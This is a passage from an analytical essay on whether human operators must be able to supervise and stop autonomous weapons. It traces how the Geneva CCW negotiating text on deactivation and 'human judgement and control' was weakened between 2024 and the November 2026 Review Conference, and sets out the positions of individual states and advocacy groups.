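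Both operators are looking at a blank screen and cannot call off the attack, even if an ambulance stops beside the tank in the last 20 seconds. The ICRC can reasonably treat the drones differently, because the first operator chose the target and saw its surroundings moments earlier. This reason is weaker if the drone flies alone for several minutes, or if its software can lose the tank behind smoke and lock on to the vehicle next to it. States that want the requirement to cover such drones would have to say so, since the usual definition leaves them out.

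Studies of how much software does without a link to an operator in current wars quickly become outdated. In early 2023, Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence in only two of the 24 munitions they studied, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. By late 2025, the ICRC was reporting the rapid integration of AI into targeting. It also warned that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

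*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the spread of modern AI beyond older, more confined systems as the urgent problem. The US defence secretary has called for armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed", and the group wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. The proposal assumes that the practice the ICRC described in 2021 will not last without a rule.

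### One operator and many weapons

Air defence crews already oversee many engagements at once. The S-400 can engage up to 36 targets simultaneously, according to sources that Bode and Watts collected. If one operator had ten seconds to check all 36 in turn, each target would get less than a third of a second. A real crew has several members and often more time, but nobody could give each target separate thought in a large attack.

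Drones add a further difficulty because each may be filming a different place. An operator with ten munitions might watch each video feed for six seconds in turn. Suppose a civilian vehicle drives into one of the filmed areas 20 seconds before a strike. The operator needs seven seconds after seeing it to judge the situation and stop the weapon, and so must look at the right feed within 13 seconds of the vehicle's arrival.

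A full round of the pictures takes 60 seconds. The operator succeeds if the vehicle arrives during the six seconds when its picture is on view, or in the 13 seconds before that picture comes round again:

**(6 + 13) / 60 = about 32 per cent**

An operator supervising three munitions takes 18 seconds to check each of them once, and always looks in time. With twenty munitions, the chance of looking in time falls to about 16 per cent, although every munition still has a working stop control.

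Software that raises an alarm when a vehicle appears would improve those odds, provided it recognised the vehicle as civilian. Swarms, whose members coordinate with one another, may be even harder to supervise. The ICRC notes that a complex swarm can behave in ways nobody programmed, so its users can predict only how likely it is to act in a given way. An operator might see every drone clearly and still not know which one was about to attack.

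## The requirement in the Geneva negotiating text, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group worked on the elements of a possible international instrument on autonomous weapons. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the governments' proposals in a draft called the rolling text and kept revising it. The first version covered deactivation, but it let a state use a self-destruct timer or similar mechanism instead of having a person able to stop the weapon. Neither that version nor the December 2025 version required anyone to supervise a weapon while it operated.

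The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a few governments insisted on late changes. On 21 November, the CCW's member states gave themselves two years to draw up an instrument based on the report's elements, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

### From "must" to "should"

The version of 26 July 2024 listed things that states "must" do so that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully. One was to limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. States would do this partly by ensuring that the weapon "can be deactivated by a human operator after activation and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. The campaign group Article 36 circulated this version among diplomats with its own remarks, as Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024). (GGE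 on LAWS is the expert group's abbreviation, and LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

Robert in den Bosch revised the text in November 2024 and May 2025. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, provides that states "should" ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have one of the same three mechanisms.

The word "timely" was a gain for the ICRC, which had used it since 2021, but the other changes weakened the clause. "Must" had become "should", and the clause no longer mentioned a human operator, so another machine could deactivate the weapon, as Russia had proposed in 2024. The clause had also moved into a list of measures for ensuring human judgement and control, introduced by "inter alia" (among other things). That phrase means only that the list is incomplete, but Türkiye and South Korea later took it to mean that the measures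 were examples.

In July 2026 the rolling text became the draft of the group's final report. According to Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the measures in paragraph 36 of the draft included the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

| Version | Stopping the weapon | Place in the text | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
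| 26 July 2024 | Deactivation by a human operator "and/or" an automatic mechanism | One way to limit duration, area and scale | "Must" |
| 18 December 2025 | Timely deactivation, by an unspecified person or system, "and/or" an automatic mechanism | A separate measure for ensuring human judgement and control | "Should", in an open-ended list |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Ability to deactivate or neutralize | Paragraph 36, on human judgement and control | Disputed: some states read the measures as mandatory |
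| Chair's suggestions, 1 September 2026 | Manual or automatic deactivation | Paragraph 38, on measures of control | No "must" or "should"; measures "include inter alia" |
| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | Uncertain from delegates' descriptions, which mention measures of control but not deactivation | Conclusions on control and human judgement | Not binding |

In July 2024 and December 2025 the clause contained neither "as appropriate" nor "where feasible", but "and/or" still gave states a choice. The munition that has no radio receiver and destroys itself after 20 minutes satisfies both versions. A munition with a receiver but no timer also satisfies both, although it may keep searching for as long as an enemy jams the signal. In the ICRC's 2024 wording, the automatic mechanism is a fallback for weapons that people cannot stop in time, whereas in the rolling text it is an equal alternative.

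The December text had an advantage over a rule about use alone, because states "must" also take its measures into account when they design and develop weapons. A government would therefore have to consider a stop control before building the munition, when adding a receiver is still easy, though it could decide against including the control.

A larger loss by December 2025 was the July 2024 version's ban on weapons "that operate without appropriate control or human judgement". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online summary of the talks, describes a similar ban in the 2024 text, with "context-appropriate human control and judgement" as the standard. The December 2025 version instead prohibits weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. A government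 that found its weapon's effects predictable enough could keep it, even if nobody could intervene after launch.

The December text included several things that a good supervisor needs, such as understandable controls, training, and measures to reduce automation bias, but it did not require a supervisor. An army could train its operators and give them an excellent display without having them supervise the weapon after launch.

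### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The central phrase in the December text is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the text, states need this judgement and control to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within the law. Al-Monitor (2026) reported during the March session that the phrase was meant for weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

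A person uses *judgement* to decide what the law requires and whether an attack would comply, and *control* to put that decision into effect. A commander might judge that a valley is free of civilians and then restrict the weapon to that valley for 20 minutes. This control is indirect because the commander sets the limits beforehand and the weapon operates within them. An operator who watches the valley and cancels a strike exercises direct control.

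*Context-appropriate* means that the right measures depend on the situation. A ship's gun firing at missiles over an empty sea needs different safeguards from a munition searching a road for trucks. Sweden told the group that it and many others had wanted "meaningful human control" and had accepted the newer phrase as a compromise. Stop Killer Robots objected to wording about an "appropriate level" of control. It argued that control should be sufficient in every situation and that only the measures for achieving it should vary. The distinction is useful because a government might otherwise argue that a difficult battlefield justifies a lower standard.

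"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" can include the power to stop a weapon, but does not guarantee it. Deactivation was one of five measures in the December list, and a state could use a timer instead. The state could therefore claim such judgement and control over a weapon that nobody could deactivate.

By the summer of 2026, the central phrase no longer included "context-appropriate". The United States had disliked the term because nobody had explained what it covered, and preferred a paragraph listing the relevant factors, such as the operational context, the weapon's capabilities and the limitations of the people using it.

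### The debate of 1 September 2026

On 1 September, the second day of the group's last session, In den Bosch proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records that he did so because several delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. In return, he offered a sentence stating that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they have determined that the use complies with humanitarian law.

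The word order matters because "human" can describe both nouns in the older phrase but only "judgement" in the new one, so a machine might supply the control. Portugal warned that governments could read the new phrase this way. The United States welcomed the change and pointed out that the group had never agreed on the term "human control". It added that weapons have had automated control measures for decades, and that these measures had put human judgements into effect.

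The United States is right that a timer carries out a decision a person made before launch, but that decision does not protect the refugees who enter the valley afterwards.

Two governments asked for wording close to the ICRC's requirement. Cuba wanted to add an "effective capacity for human intervention, correction or deactivation of the system", and to restore the older phrase, because it thought control could not be effective without human judgement first. Its proposal covered intervention short of switching the weapon off, which the rolling text's deactivation clause did not.

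Ireland proposed that people keep the judgement needed to determine whether the weapon's effects will be lawful, and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". It argued that a decision made before activation is worth less the longer the weapon operates, and it wanted to prevent one such decision from substituting for human judgement "indefinitely".

Ireland's wording would have been the best addition to the text, because it protects the refugees in the valley without requiring a radio link or constant attention. Its weakness is that Ireland also accepted that control may be indirect, so an army could argue that a timer gives effect to its commander's judgement throughout a 20-minute mission. That argument would be much harder to make for a weapon that searches for six hours. Ireland said that existing practice already meets the standard, which is roughly true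 of ships' guns and missile batteries but not of mines or sensor-fused munitions.

Switzerland took a position between these proposals and the chair's. It could accept control through measures taken before or during use, and understood that an acceptable text would not imply constant direct supervision. But it insisted that an assessment before the attack was not enough by itself, and that armed forces must put the technical and operational measures into practice. Italy asked the group to keep the sub-paragraph on automatic and manual deactivation as "additional protection". The European Union supported the whole list of measures.

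Other states wanted the measures to be less binding. South Korea regarded them as examples and said that what is feasible depends on the circumstances. The United States proposed that people consider, in good faith and based on the information available at the time, which control measures are "feasible". This would have restored the exception that the expert group's chair had attached to interruption in 2023.

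The United States also came closest to asking for no general rule on deactivation. It preferred a longer list of options for each state to choose from. The American delegate found it difficult to see how the sub-paragraphs on mission parameters and on deactivation would qualify if the group insisted on measures that are always necessary.

This argument has some merit for sensor-fused munitions, which nobody could stop in time anyway. But an optional list also exempts munitions that search for hours, which a rule with an exception for very short searches would still cover.

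### Türkiye and "constant direct human control"

Türkiye objected to the draft more systematically than most states. On 1 September it asked the chair to restore an earlier sentence stating that the text "does not imply constant direct human control". It argued that human control over the use of force is not a rule of customary law, because states have neither practised it consistently nor accepted it as a legal obligation. It supported human control as a policy but wanted the word "should" restored.

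A clause in the draft required a person to authorise any change to the weapon's mission parameters. Türkiye wanted this to apply only while the weapon was in active operation, and suggested that a person might authorise the later use of a modified weapon instead of each modification. It feared that a weapon cut off from its operators by jamming would otherwise be unable to defend itself, navigate safely or complete its mission.

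On the evening of 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and do not oblige states to keep a weapon under direct human control the whole time, according to the United Nations transcript. It understood paragraph 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

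The statement is less of an obstacle to the ICRC's requirement than it appears, because the ICRC asked for effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time, not for an operator to steer the weapon or approve every action. Hardly anyone in the debate was asking for constant direct control. Ireland's own proposal included the same disclaimer, and Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that control does not mean constant direct control.

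Ireland and Türkiye disagree about what is still required without constant control. Ireland holds that people must be able to act on their judgement until the operation ends. Under Türkiye's interpretation, parameters that a person approved before launch may be enough for at least some functions, and no new legal standard requires more. This interpretation does not bind the other states, but it shows how a government could endorse the September text and still field a weapon that continues its mission after the link fails.

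### Which weapons the text covers

A clause on stopping autonomous weapons applies only to weapons that the text defines as autonomous. Sari quotes the adopted definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The definition covers weapons and connected components that are together "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

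In den Bosch stated for the record that a system's capability counts, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. A Phalanx gun would presumably be covered even though it is designed to destroy missiles, because it could also hit an aircraft with people aboard. Sari points out that the definition may extend much further, to networked sensors and software that are merely capable of contributing to an attack.

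A weapon falls outside the definition if its users have chosen a specific target or group of targets. Norway gave the example of a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. In den Bosch explained that the exception does not cover a class of targets from which the system picks. The definition therefore excludes a drone that loses its link after an operator has locked it on to one tank.

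Brazil feared that this exception was too wide, and wanted it to depend on the circumstances of the attack as well. Suppose an officer assigns a drone one particular lorry and lets it search for several hours. The officer has chosen a specific target but does not know whether the lorry will be in an army depot or outside a school when the drone finds it. This weapon needs a stop control about as much as one that searches by target type. China opposed making the moment of engagement a condition, because the operator of a weapon triggered by its target can never determine that moment. It thought the condition would have brought many non-autonomous weapons into the text.

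### What campaigners and the ICRC asked for

Article 36 welcomed the deactivation clause in 2024 as one way to limit a weapon's duration, area and scale, but cautioned against treating such mechanisms "as a solution in themselves". It also wanted designers to ensure that users could exercise meaningful control, which would cover the missing radio receiver. The group predicted that states would weaken the text, that they were unlikely to agree on it, and that the CCW would not produce a treaty. States did weaken the text, but they agreed on it.

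Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) urged governments to keep everything in the rolling text that helps ensure meaningful human control. In September the coalition called the four sub-paragraphs on control, including the one on deactivation, crucial to the value of the whole text. It regretted that the chair had dropped a clause confining weapons to a defined perimeter and to military targets. It also opposed his proposal to delete a limit on the number of engagements, arguing that a system that could carry out unlimited attacks seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

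Human Rights Watch asked governments to adopt the July draft, either unchanged or strengthened. It recommended keeping the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon, and adding the word "human" to both judgement and control. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that to later negotiations.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) divides its requests into elements to preserve and elements to add, and lists human judgement and control among those to preserve. The ICRC called the measures in paragraph 36(a) to (d) practical guidance and wrote that their level of detail "must not be lost". It asked states to keep the clause on deactivation but did not propose strengthening it.

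Its two proposed additions concerned targets:

- a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons that people trigger, or whose target profile represents people;
- a rule restricting all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

The second had a precedent in the December 2025 text, which restricted the weapons to "military objects", and the ICRC wanted it back.

In the August paper, the ICRC therefore asked for less on supervision than its own treaty language does. It did not request a duty to supervise, or a rule that an automatic mechanism may replace a person only where human control is not feasible. This was probably a tactical choice, because the ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for starting negotiations, and reopening a clause that several governments already wanted to weaken could have led to the clause being lost. For the rules a treaty should eventually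 contain, the ICRC referred readers to its December 2025 legal paper, which includes the stronger wording. But a delegate who read only the August paper would have seen two omissions from the draft identified, neither of which concerned supervision.

### The report of 4 September

UNODA lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before the adoption. Diplomats who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post described some of what happened between the two texts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency's summary of the Post's article, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) adds that diplomats from the two countries reworked the text in the final 15 hours and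 deleted a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

*U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that the Post had three sources and had seen documents. Austria's public account supports the outline of the Post's report. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

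The drafts were less strict than the phrase about reviewing targets may suggest. The December 2025 version did not require anyone to approve each target. Its closest clause called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. The loss of "predictable and reliable" affects supervision more directly. The ICRC had listed predictability among the elements states must retain, because it makes human control meaningful.

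It is less certain what became of the clause on deactivation. Delegates described the adopted text at the preparatory meeting, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript:

- *In den Bosch* said that the report requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them and contains "relevant measures".
- *France* listed subjects that were absent, among them limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters. Deactivation was not on the list.
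- *Panama* regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.
- *Italy* said that people exercise control directly or indirectly, and that measures put this into practice.

France's silence is weak evidence that some form of deactivation survived, because France was only giving examples. Panama's complaint suggests the opposite but does not mention deactivation. Even if the clause survived intact, the report allows people to exercise control indirectly, and Panama emphasised that the report's elements are not binding.

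Supporters of a treaty were disappointed but did not reject the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the text did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The United States called the paragraphs on control and human judgement a critical advance. Russia welcomed the consensus and repeated that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control.

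### The Review Conference decision of 21 November

The September report asked the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By then, more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, up from 42 in September 2025, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a research group linked to the Stop Killer Robots coalition. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

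The governments disagreed about what more discussion could achieve. Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the issues would not settle the remaining disputes. India wanted structured deliberation to continue, partly so that states could share their experience of applying the agreed elements. France preferred negotiations but would accept another mandate if consensus required it. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting time, and for further work on how existing law applies to these weapons. Switzerland was open to an instrument that combined binding and non-binding parts.

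*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night, tracing the wording almost hour by hour. Løvold's judgements are partisan, as he writes for Lex International, a Geneva funding organisation that criticised the opponents of negotiations. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

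At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen contained the phrase "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia.

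The deletion of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more for the ICRC's requirement than the change of verb. The ICRC had proposed human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation as a restriction on weapons that states would still allow. States have not agreed that the new instrument will restrict anything. They have also not decided whether it will be binding, so even a clause that copied the ICRC's words might end up in a political declaration.

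Negotiations start from the September elements, and any government, including one satisfied with indirect control, can block an addition by withholding its consent. Cuba or Ireland can again propose a control that lets a human stop the weapon, but would have to persuade the states that resisted one in September.

The American request for more work on existing law gives supporters of a stop control another way to argue for it. If the instrument mainly explains how current rules apply, they can base the control on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. That duty appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined, so the argument would have to rest on the customary rule, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. The ICRC's later wording, which includes the qualifier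 "maximum extent feasible", suits such an instrument better than the unqualified 2021 version.
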